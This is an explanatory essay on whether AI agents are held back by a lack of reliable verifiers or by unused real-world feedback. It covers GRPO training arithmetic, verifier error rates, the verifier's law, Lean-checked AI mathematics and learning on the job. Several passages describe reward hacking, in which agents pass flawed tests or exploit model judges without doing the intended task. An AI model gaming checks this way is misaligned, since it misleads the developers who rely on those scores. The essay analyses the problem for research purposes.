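# Whether verifiable or unverifiable feedback limits the capability of AI agents

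## How agents learn from feedback and what makes it verifiable

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and reacting to the results. Agents write software, handle support requests, do research online and book travel. Developers improve them largely through reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts a task and a training program uses feedback on how it did to adjust the model so that successful behavior becomes more likely. Much recent progress has come from feedback based on what a computer can check by itself, such as whether a program passes its tests or a math answer matches the answer key.

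Researchers disagree about what now limits this process. Some think too few tasks come with a reliable automatic check of success. Others think agents already receive plenty of feedback but fail to learn from it, because it comes late, is noisy, is hard to check or is never used in training. A third group expects neither problem to last. Judging between these views requires some vocabulary and a fairly exact understanding of how the training works.

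### Attempts, rewards and verifiers

Suppose a traveler asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon that lands before noon on Thursday. An attempt is one complete run at this task, from the request to the agent's last message. Researchers also call it a rollout, trajectory or trial. A verifier is any procedure for checking whether the attempt succeeded. The reward is the number the verifier passes to the training program, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.

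A verifier's verdict depends on what it can inspect. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also uses flight booking as an example. An agent may end its run by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A verifier that reads only the agent's messages will pass some attempts that a database check would fail.

A verifier can be code, another AI model or a person. In Anthropic's comparison, code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it mishandles valid answers that come in an unexpected form. A model judge can grade free-form work, but it costs more and may give different verdicts on the same attempt. Expert human judgment is the standard for calibrating model judges, but it is slow and expensive. Most training requires too many verdicts for people to provide. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on an AI model for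 mathematics from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training on about 144,000 questions with 64 attempts at each. One pass through a set that size requires about nine million verdicts.

Verifiable feedback is a judgment of success from a check that is fast, repeatable and closely tied to real success. Unverifiable feedback is information about how an attempt went that no such check can confirm, such as a user's complaint. What counts as verifiable depends on what the checker knows. The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* gives the example of competition math, where checking a solution is trivial with the answer key but almost as hard as solving the problem without it. The same holds for a programming task with and without a set of tests. Whether a task is verifiable therefore depends partly on how much someone has spent on answer keys and tests.

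### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Training on such checks is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly documented language model and modifies an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the older method, people compare a model's responses, developers train a separate "reward model" to predict which response people would prefer, and the language model then learns to score well with the reward model. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a verification function and kept the rest of the procedure. A correct response earned a fixed reward of 10 and any other response earned 0, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

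That first use covered only about 30,000 prompts, made up of school and competition math problems and instructions with constraints that a program can test. On a set of grade-school math problems, the smaller version of the model improved from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the larger version, already at 93.5%, did not change. The approach has since spread, and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes it as the basis of most open reasoning models.

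The training loop runs as follows:

1. The training program picks a task and has the current model attempt it several times. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward.
3. The program compares each reward with the others in the group and computes an "advantage", a number for how much better or worse than usual the attempt did.
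4. The program adjusts the model's parameters so that the choices made in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.
5. The updated model makes new attempts, on this task or another.

The most common rule for step 3 is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. Earlier practice trained a second model, about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO drops the second model and uses the group's own average as the standard of comparison. In its simplest form, for a group of G attempts with rewards r(1) to r(G), the advantage of attempt i is:

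A(i) = r(i) − mean of r(1), …, r(G)

If two of eight attempts at the Lisbon booking pass, the mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. Each passing attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each failing attempt has an advantage of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The eight advantages sum to zero, and each success gets three times the weight of a failure because there were three times as many failures. If six attempts had passed, the advantages would be +0.25 for a success and −0.75 for a failure.

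If all eight attempts fail, the mean reward is 0, every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0, and the model does not change. This is true even if one attempt found the right flight and failed on the payment page while another never opened the airline's site. The model also does not change if all eight attempts succeed, because every advantage is again 0.

The original formula also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which turns +0.75 and −0.25 into about +1.73 and −0.58. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues for dropping the division because it gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. With or without the division, a group with no successes produces no update. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, with the division, a group of G attempts with k successes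 contributes an update proportional to √(k(G − k))/G, which is largest when half the attempts succeed and zero when all succeed or all fail.

Groups of attempts often give no training signal because all the attempts succeed or all fail. If the model solves a task with probability p, this happens in a group of G attempts with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For a task that the model solves one time in twenty, a group of eight gives no signal about 66% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 math problems with recorded success rates for one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and found that 44% of problems would give no signal with groups of eight, and 17% would still give none with groups of 64. These figures are calculated from one fixed model's record, and another model would have a different mix of easy and hard problems. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) points out that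 clever task selection can move effort to tasks that give a signal but cannot create a signal on a task that the model never solves. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) describes the same problem in training agents that use tools.

How much this reduces performance is harder to establish. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared checkpoints from two training runs and found a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's performance. Some of that correlation is expected anyway, since a better model will fail every attempt on fewer problems. Failing every attempt also doesn't always mean that the task is too hard for the agent. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task or its verifier is most likely broken.

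RLVR differs from training on human preferences in where the reward comes from. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the two procedures as very similar, and *DeepSeekMath* first ran GRPO with a learned reward model. GRPO's arithmetic works on any set of numbers. A reward model can score an essay or an apology to a customer, for which no answer key exists, but its score is a prediction of what people would approve. A programmatic check measures something narrower, usually more reliably.

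### How verifiers err

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines a verifier's false-positive rate as the share of wrong attempts that it passes, and its false-negative rate as the share of right attempts that it fails. Because the false-positive rate is a share of wrong attempts only, a verifier with a low rate can still pass more wrong attempts than right ones when the agent rarely succeeds. For example, if an agent succeeds in 10 of 1,000 attempts and the verifier passes every right attempt and 2% of wrong ones, about 20 wrong attempts will pass alongside the 10 right ones. About two-thirds of the attempts rewarded in training are then wrong.

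Ordinary verifiers make both errors. Gupta and Joshi mention answer checkers that compare text, which may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers (a false negative). Their examples of false positives include model judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon. They also cite an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks, in which repeated attacks produced a repair that was known to be wrong but passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

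Some cases are hard to classify. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, and that the result was better for the customer than the expected solution. Anthropic treats this as a limitation of the test, but an airline might well think the test was right to fail the model. A false positive is defined in terms of a "wrong" result, and whether a result is wrong depends on what someone intended. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, argues that no verifier can measure intention directly. Tests, written criteria and reward models are all computable substitutes for it.

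Reward hacking is passing the verifier's check without doing the intended task. If the verifier for the Lisbon booking looks only for a reservation under the traveler's name, a reservation for the wrong day will pass. Such false positives make reward hacking possible, and the agent can find them without access to the verifier's code. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* notes that repeated rewards are enough. The GRPO formula shows why. Suppose seven of eight attempts fail and the eighth passes only because of a flaw in the verifier. The mean reward is 0.125, so the eighth attempt receives an advantage of +0.875, more than either real success received in the earlier example, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever made it pass.

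Even with a verifier that never errs, it is hard to tell which steps of an attempt caused its success or failure, a problem called credit assignment. Standard GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word that the model wrote) the advantage of the whole attempt. This worked tolerably for short answers. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that typical responses in the early years of human-feedback training were about 500 tokens long. Agents now take from ten to more than a hundred turns per attempt, and in one software-repair setup the average was about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A single wrong tool call at the third turn can make such an attempt fail, and training then discourages dozens of sound later actions as much as the mistake.

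### Four defects of feedback

"Bad feedback" can mean several things, and the flight booking can illustrate them all.

Feedback may arrive late. Suppose an agent misspells a traveler's name on a plane ticket, and three weeks later the airline refuses to let the traveler board. Nobody disputes these facts, and anyone can check them. But by then the agent has made thousands of other bookings, and no one can rerun this one to see whether a different choice would have gone better.

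Feedback can be noisy, meaning that it is right on average but often wrong in individual cases. For example, a program can immediately check an agent's choice of fare against the cheapest on the market, but if fares change by the minute, it will sometimes reject a good choice and accept a poor one.

Feedback may be impossible to confirm. Suppose an agent books a trip, and seconds later the traveler writes that this is not the kind of trip they had in mind. The remark may be sincere and useful, but no database records whether the agent did badly or the traveler changed their mind.

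Some feedback may never be used in training. Suppose an airline's site rejects a traveler's date of birth because the agent typed it in the wrong format. The agent reads the error message, corrects the date and completes the booking. The attempt earns a reward of 1, but training does not use the error message as a separate signal.

Feedback can have one of these defects without the others. A compiler error is about as checkable as feedback can be, since anyone can rerun the compiler and get the same error. Yet Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* that standard RLVR learns only from the final score, although many training environments also return error messages and failing tests. One of their examples gives the type of error (a division by zero), the line of code and the input that triggered it. An agent may well see such a message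 during the attempt and act on it, but the standard update gives the model no way to learn from its content. The paper proposes self-distillation, which trains the model to act without the message as it would act after seeing it.

User complaints, by contrast, can be prompt and put to use without being verifiable. Anthropic describes teams whose users report that an agent "feels worse" after a change. These reports arrive quickly and lead developers to search for a bug, but the developers can only guess whether the agent got worse.

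It is useful to distinguish these defects because they need different fixes. A larger sample will average out random noise, but it will not make the boarding refusal arrive sooner. A better verifier would help with the traveler's vague complaint but not with the discarded error message, which was already reliable.

### What it means for feedback to be a limit

The question of whether verifiable or unverifiable feedback limits agents is ambiguous because the same situation can be described either way. For example, one researcher would say that planning a pleasant week in Portugal is a task with no verifier. Another would say that it has only unverifiable feedback, namely whatever the traveler says during and after the trip. Both are right, but they would propose different remedies. The first would build a check that captures what makes a trip pleasant, and the second would build a learning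 method that can use the traveler's remarks as they are.

Anthropic recommends turning failures that users report into test cases. This converts a complaint that can't be checked into a test that works for every later version of the agent. Someone has to decide what the complaint meant, though, and some of its content will be lost. Training on the complaint directly avoids that work, but the agent may learn from a user who was mistaken.

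The ambiguity also affects general claims about verifiability. Kyars writes in *What is RLVR?*, the preface to an online textbook, that the more verifiable a task is, the more a model can improve at it, and gives writing as an example of a very unverifiable task. This claim is a version of what researchers call the verifier's law. It may be true of current methods, but it would stop being true if someone found a way to train a model well on readers' comments about its writing, even though writing would be no more verifiable than before.

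In some situations the disagreement is about more than wording. When all eight attempts fail and the verifier is correct about every one, a more accurate verifier adds nothing, but a method that learns from error messages still has information to learn from. When a test suite passes bad work, a more efficient way of learning from its verdicts will make the agent learn to produce bad work sooner.

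Here, the "limit" is the constraint whose loosening would raise the capability of agents most, with everything else unchanged. Suppose two laboratories have the same model and computing budget. One keeps today's training methods but receives reliable verifiers for all the tasks that now lack them. The other keeps today's verifiers but receives a method that learns as much as possible from every correction, complaint and delayed result. If the first laboratory ends up with much more capable agents, verifiers were the limit. If the second does, the limit was learning from unverifiable feedback.

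No one can run this experiment in full, and the answer may vary by task and from year to year. The two constraints may also interact, so that loosening both improves capability by more than the sum of the gains from loosening each alone. Something else, such as computing power or the model's starting ability, may matter more than either. The definition still sets a useful standard of proof. Verifiers make mistakes and developers discard feedback, but showing that either one limits capability requires measuring how much capability is lost because of it.

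## The view that missing and unreliable verifiers are the limit

Many people who train AI agents think that agents lack good verifiers more than anything else. Some stress that many tasks have no verifier, and point out that AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and more slowly in work that nobody knows how to grade automatically. Others stress that verifiers are unreliable, and that even programming tests stop being a good guide once an agent is skilled enough. Both groups would advise a laboratory to spend spare money on verifiers.

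### The verifier's law

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, gives the best-known statement of the view in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). He begins by observing that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people.

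The law has two parts. The ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify will be solved by AI". How verifiable a task is depends on five conditions:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: a computer can check many solutions at the same time.
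- Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from worst to best.

Wei explains the law by how neural networks learn, which is through many small adjustments to their parameters, called gradient steps. When all five conditions hold, training can take many steps, and each one carries a lot of information. Slow checks mean fewer steps, and noise in the checks means each step carries less information. A plain pass or fail doesn't show how close a failed attempt came.

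Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions to a problem, scores them and builds on the best ones. It can solve problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 hexagons of side 1. A computer can score any arrangement immediately, and even a slightly smaller outer hexagon is an improvement. Wei argues that the system can fit itself closely to one problem because an unsolved scientific problem needs only one good answer. Machine learning researchers would normally object to this, since they want a system to do well on new problems. In 2025 he expected that within a few years AI would solve every solvable problem that meets all five conditions.

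*The verifiability gradient* quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI: "Software 2.0 easily automates what you can verify." Software 2.0 is his name for programs produced by training rather than written by a programmer. He says a task should be resettable, so that the agent can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts with few resources; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each attempt. Unlike Wei's conditions, which all concern the check, Karpathy's first two concern the task. This difference matters for agents because replayable tasks may be scarce even where verifiers are good. For example, a program can instantly confirm a flight reservation, but no developer will let an agent practice by repeatedly buying real tickets.

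The idea long predates current training methods. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001) that an AI system can build up knowledge "only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself". He compared two game-playing programs. The chess computer Deep Blue tested each possible move by searching the positions that could follow, but it scored those positions with a formula that people had tuned and it never assessed. The backgammon program TD-Gammon improved its own scoring formula. Sutton warned that where people have to do the checking, a system's knowledge will stay "limited in size to what people can monitor and understand themselves".

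However, the essay supports only part of the modern view. Sutton wanted AI systems to check themselves, and one of his examples of a belief to check is whether Leslie will be in her office if he takes her a bagel. An agent could find out by going there, without anyone writing a test. Researchers who think agents should learn more from ordinary experience could also cite the essay.

### Verifiers that wear out

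*The Verification Horizon*, a paper by the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's AI models, argues that coding agents now produce complicated programs with ease and that the harder job is to make sure a program is right. Jason Wei takes nearly the opposite view of programming. He counts a website like Instagram among the tasks that are easy to verify, because any layperson can quickly see whether it works, even though engineers need years to write it. But a visitor who sees the photos load can't tell whether the site stores passwords where a thief could read them.

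The argument assumes that every verifier is a substitute for what someone intended. People often cannot say in full what they want until a wrong result shows them what they left out, and no one can list all such results in advance. A good verifier therefore has to be scalable, faithful and robust. A scalable verifier can give as many verdicts as training requires. A faithful one reflects most of what the user wanted. A robust one stays faithful on unusual inputs and when training rewards an agent for finding its weak points.

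According to *The Verification Horizon*, each of the usual verifiers lacks scalability, faithfulness to the user's intent, or robustness to exploitation. Programming tests are scalable and fairly robust, but they check only a small part of what the user wants. A model judge is scalable and can consider the whole request, but an improving agent learns to exploit it. Human experts are faithful and robust, but there are far too few of them.

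The team concludes that no fixed verifier can keep working as an agent improves. The verifier's rewards guide the agent well at first, but later the agent may turn to reward hacking, or it may pass nearly every task honestly and have nothing more to learn from the verdicts. Developers then have to improve the verifier before the agent can make further progress, and eventually the new verifier stops working too. The team therefore writes that verification must "co-evolve with the generator". In experiments with programming tests, the team raised the share of tasks solved without cheating from 40% to 61% by screening tasks and monitoring agents' behavior. This is the kind of evidence the view needs, because it measures a gain from better verification, but it does not show how that gain compares with what a better way of learning from feedback would have achieved.

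The paper also appeals to Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program behaves as intended. This is weaker support than it may seem, because a verifier doesn't have to handle every possible program. It can reject any program whose correctness is unclear, and the agent can then try a simpler one or supply a proof. The argument from intent is harder to answer, since even a perfect proof shows only that a program meets its written specification.

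Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, the abstract of a talk at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, makes the broadest claim, that progress is "increasingly bottlenecked by verification asymmetry". It contrasts rapid gains in mathematics and code with limited progress on tasks where verification is "weak or delayed", such as planning research or making strategic decisions. Scale AI sells training data and training environments, so it stands to gain if this is true. The phrase "weak or delayed" also combines two different problems. A result that arrives after six months may still be fully checkable, and slow progress on such tasks fits the rival view just as well. The abstract also attributes 70–80% of the failures of agents that work with images to visual perception, not reasoning. Better checks might help to train perception, but a shortage of them is not the obvious explanation for those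 failures.

### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics provides the best evidence for this view. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* (2025), an interviewer asked OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei (not the author of the verifier's law) whether AI would a year later be solving Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. He answered that they were "still very far away". In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, although a mathematician who had been working on related problems disputes the credit. On October 6 the company released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Ten days later, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally".

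Mathematics also has reliable verification, which this view treats as decisive. A member of OpenAI's team explains in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* that readers will agree about a proof more easily than about a poem. Some proofs also have an excellent automatic verifier in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI used Lean to train a model years ago. A forum post from that time, *OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems*, quotes the company's description of the process, in which each new proof became training data and the improved model went on to prove harder statements. The startup Axiom works in a similar way today. Its system translates a problem into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate checker verifies each step, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*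 (2026).

It is less clear that the October results came about this way. The blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) reports that about 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%, so more than half of the papers appeared without a machine check. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises more Lean proofs as it obtains them but does not explain what feedback the model learned from.

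Even where a Lean proof exists, the agents may have found the argument first. According to OpenAI's account of that result, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), the agents arrived at their solution after about 88 hours, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it. So the agents found the argument before Lean had verified the whole of it. They may still have learned to argue so well from Lean's feedback during training.

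In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language. Alexander Wei wrote in his announcement, which opens the forum discussion *openai claims imo gold medal*, that progress on such proofs required "going beyond the RL paradigm of clear-cut, verifiable rewards". He told Sequoia Capital that earlier work had concentrated on verifiable rewards and that his team was excited by gains on "hard-to-verify tasks". The team avoided the formal proof language Lean because people can reason informally about far more of the world than they can formalize. Three former olympiad medalists graded each of the model's olympiad proofs and had to agree, but the team did not reveal who or what had graded proofs during training.

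One commenter in *openai claims imo gold medal* argued that proofs are not hard to verify, because in principle anyone can translate them into a formal language and run a checker. Training might have exploited this formal structure, in which case we could learn little from the result about agents acting in the real world. Another commenter replied that "hard to verify" was a fair term for pages of text that take experts hours to grade, compared with a number that a program can match against an answer key. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also exposes a weakness in the verifier view. If a model judge that reads a proof counts as a verifier, the olympiad result is another success for verifiers, but a model judge can also read a business plan, so it is no longer clear which tasks lack a verifier. If only a formal checker like Lean counts, some of the best recent evidence may come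 from training that didn't use a verifier.

The few errors found so far suggest that the model can write mostly correct proofs that no machine has checked, though mathematicians may find more errors as they read more of the papers. OpenAI warned in its notes on the release that results without Lean proofs may contain mistakes, according to *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026). By mid-November the company had withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, all of them from the roughly 400 without Lean code. Leech and colleagues counted 14 other papers that needed repairs, which they call normal for research mathematics.

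Lean proofs have the same gap between check and intent that the Qwen Team describes. Lean confirms that a proof establishes a statement written in code, but not that the statement is the theorem people had in mind. Xena gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The statement in the code is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

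Any expert would spot that one, but Axiom's Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem in algebra, is a harder case. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise. The gap can also be very small. Leech and colleagues note that the Lean statement of one of the most important October results, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, is nine lines long and uses a definition from Lean's standard library.

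Lean is also a partial counterexample to the Qwen Team's claim that verifiers become inadequate as agents improve. The same kind of check used to guide a model through school competition problems in 2022 is now used to certify research. Lean has had at least one bug that affected its soundness, and checking isn't always quick. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, and Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile it, then succeeded on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores. Still, Lean can check the proofs that agents now produce, and most of the difficulty is now in writing the right statement to prove.

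Open problems fit the verifier's law badly in one respect. AlphaEvolve can shrink a hexagon gradually, but an attempt to prove a conjecture either succeeds or fails, so a model would learn nothing from training on the conjecture itself until its first success. A model that proves a conjecture in a few hours must have learned the necessary skill elsewhere. Leech and colleagues count only 21% of the October results as counterexamples, which often suit guess-and-check search. The rest were general proofs. To explain those proofs, a defender of the law must also claim that skill learned on checkable problems transfers to new ones.

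OpenAI's model also failed on most of the problems it tried, producing results on 372 of about 4,000, or 9%. Proofs for the others would have been about as easy to check as the proofs it found, so differences in verifiability do not explain which problems it solved.

### A correlation without a constant

There is no unit for how verifiable a task is or for how easily a model learns it, and nobody has estimated a constant that connects the two, so the word "proportional" in the verifier's law describes a correlation with a plausible explanation rather than a measured relationship. As evidence for the law, Jason Wei observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. He adds that a benchmark that fails his first four conditions would struggle to become popular. This weakens his evidence, because if researchers adopt only benchmarks they can check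 easily, the solved benchmarks will be checkable whether or not checkability causes progress. A fair comparison would include tasks that are hard to check, with progress measured in some slow and expensive way, such as by panels of experts.

The law's second part applies only to tasks that are "possible to solve", so a defender can always say that the 3,600 or so problems left over from October were not yet possible to solve. This part can be tested only with a deadline, such as Wei's "next few years".

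The correlation may also reflect where AI companies put their effort. According to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, an account of a 2026 talk, Karpathy himself said that models do well on whatever the companies happened to include in training. His example was chess, at which GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5. Chess was equally checkable for both models, but the training data had changed. Companies may concentrate on mathematics and code because answers there are easy to check, in which case verifiability is still the underlying cause. But they may also concentrate on code because customers pay for it.

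The way training works is better evidence for this view than the record of benchmarks. Under GRPO a model learns only from its rewards, so good verifiers matter for this method. The verifier's law does not settle whether another method could work without them.

### What the view predicts

Jason Wei expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI far more capable at tasks that are easy to verify than at the rest. Karpathy has a milder view. He thinks AI will eventually be able to automate everything, and that verifiability mainly determines the order. If he is right, a shortage of verifiers delays progress in a field but doesn't limit how far it can go.

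Both versions imply that a new verifier for a neglected field should produce a jump in capability there, even if the model and the training method stay the same. Karpathy's advice to startup founders depends on this prediction. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* reports his advice that a founder who can build a verifiable environment in a field that the large laboratories ignore can train a model that excels in it. Such a jump would be especially good evidence if the founder's company had already trained on its customers' comments and gained little.

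If the Qwen Team is right, and developers leave a verifier unchanged for long enough, the agent's scores should keep rising, or stay near the maximum, while the quality of its work stops improving. A company that keeps rebuilding its verifiers should pull ahead of one with the same computing power that does not.

Better verifiers should help less where attempts are slow, because even an instant and perfect check at the end would hardly shorten the process. Noam Brown, another member of OpenAI's olympiad team, told Sequoia Capital that testing a model that thinks for 1,500 hours takes 1,500 hours.

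It would be strong evidence against this view if agents became much better at work such as negotiation or strategy by learning from feedback that nobody could check, without new verifiers. OpenAI's olympiad team intended its methods to be useful beyond mathematics, so they are a natural test. Gains in other fields where experts agree on the right answer would be consistent with the view, but equally large gains in fields where experts disagree would be very hard to reconcile with it.

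## The view that unused real-world feedback is the limit

People who hold the opposing view think agents would gain more from learning from what happens when people use them than from a larger supply of automatic checks. Users constantly correct agents, abandon the drafts agents write and discover their mistakes, but little of this information goes into training. Developers normally freeze a released model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, so nothing one user says changes how the model treats the next.

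### Why employers pay people

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, has made the fullest case for this view. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The AI researcher answered that this was a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that".

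Patel thinks this answer overlooks that people are worth hiring because they can learn each small task from a few remarks and some practice. A developer could train a model to spot macrophages on slides as this laboratory prepares them, but another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist's next small task would need its own training program. With a person, nobody has to build what Patel calls "schleppy training loops" (schleppy means tedious) for every part of the job.

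The example fits the verifier's law poorly because the task is easy to verify, at least for an expert with labeled slides. The difficulty is that a job contains hundreds of such tasks, each of which may matter to only a few people.

Patel also treats AI companies' spending on practice environments as evidence. These environments teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argues that this spending is wasted if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, AI that can do most human jobs is not close. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that the environments are meant to produce general skill, not to cover every task. It may also be cheaper to teach Excel once than to have every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools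 but thinks people underrate how much of a job is particular to one company.

### Learning from consequences

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) is by David Silver, who led Google DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Rich Sutton, the reinforcement learning pioneer who wrote about verification in 2001. They argue more broadly that AI trained on human writing and ratings will run short of useful data, and that agents will then have to learn mostly from data they generate by acting, in "streams" of experience that last for months or years.

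Silver and Sutton mainly object to "human prejudgement". An expert who rates a cake recipe without baking it is predicting the result, and an agent trained on such ratings can't discover a good recipe that experts underrate. They propose that the agent learn from the results of its actions, such as whether the people who ate the cake liked it. They think these "grounded" signals are plentiful, and their examples include exam results, sales, energy use and resting heart rate. A user would state a goal, such as getting fitter, and a learned reward function would select and combine the measurements that fit it. The reward function would change if the user was dissatisfied.

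Some of the evidence in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" supports the verifier view instead. One of its leading examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by practicing with a proof checker. AlphaProof learned from experience, but its feedback came from a nearly perfect verifier. Heart rates and exam results are also easy to check, but they are hard to learn from because they come late and have many causes. A user's heart rate may fall because of the agent's advice or because the user left a stressful job.

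Silver and Sutton concede that earlier reinforcement learning never moved from simulators with precise rewards to open-ended problems. They believe today's technology can, with the right algorithms. Patel doubts that today's training methods learn efficiently enough.

### Discarded, compressed or scarce

People who say that AI companies waste feedback may mean any of three things.

People who say that feedback limits AI agents may mean that companies throw the feedback away. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, start from the premise that every action an agent takes produces a "next state", such as a user's reply, a tool's output or a changed screen. They write that no existing system for training agents learns from these next states live, and they built one that does. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel estimates that AI companies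 use 30–50% of their computing power to run models for users, and says this work does almost nothing to improve the models. Yet a company finds out what people use its model for, and where it goes wrong, only when the model is deployed. Patel compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who gets more and more classroom case studies but never an internship.

Patel's estimate doesn't show how much useful information is wasted, though, because it measures computing, and much of what users ask must be repetitive. Companies also use more of this information than he implies. Developers turn complaints into test cases, and Patel himself says the coding tool Cursor trains its Tab feature on which suggested edits programmers accept, across more than 400 million requests a day. If discarding the information were the whole problem, other companies could solve it by recording their sessions and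 training on them as Cursor does.

A second complaint is that training compresses rich feedback into a single number. Suppose a user writes, "you should have checked the file first." Wang and colleagues point out that this remark is both evaluative (the agent did badly) and directive (it should have checked the file). RLVR can use only the evaluation. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, however long the attempt was. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord estimates that training on the longest chains of reasoning yields less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. A method that learns from the user's words, such as self-distillation, would remedy this.

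But compression helps a model keep what it already knows, Patel notes, because reinforcement learning changes the model only as much as the outcome requires. Silver and Sutton's reward function would also reduce everything to one number. They object to where the number comes from, not to using only one.

More fundamentally, Patel claims that the feedback is too scarce for the way models now learn. Even if a company kept every session and used every word, one workplace might still supply too few examples. Cursor's feature can learn because millions of programmers give it the same kind of signal about the same task. Six months of corrections from one accounting firm would be plenty for a new employee but far too little for current training methods. Someone founding a rocket company or running for the Senate may get only one attempt. If Patel is right, the limit is sample efficiency, meaning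 how much a learner improves from each example.

### How large the gap is

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, also from June 2026, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens uses 100,000 times as much language as the person, and one trained on 200 trillion uses a million times as much. Patel also says that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times more data than the teenager, even if all 16 earlier years of life count as preparation.

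The usual objection is that evolution trained people in advance. Patel replies that the human genome is about three gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while leading models take up terabytes, so the genome is too small to hold a trained brain. Evolution more likely supplied a good way of learning, which is what he says AI lacks. Others object that his count leaves out sight and sound, which would raise a child's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. He answers that people who are blind or deaf receive much less of this data and are just as intelligent.

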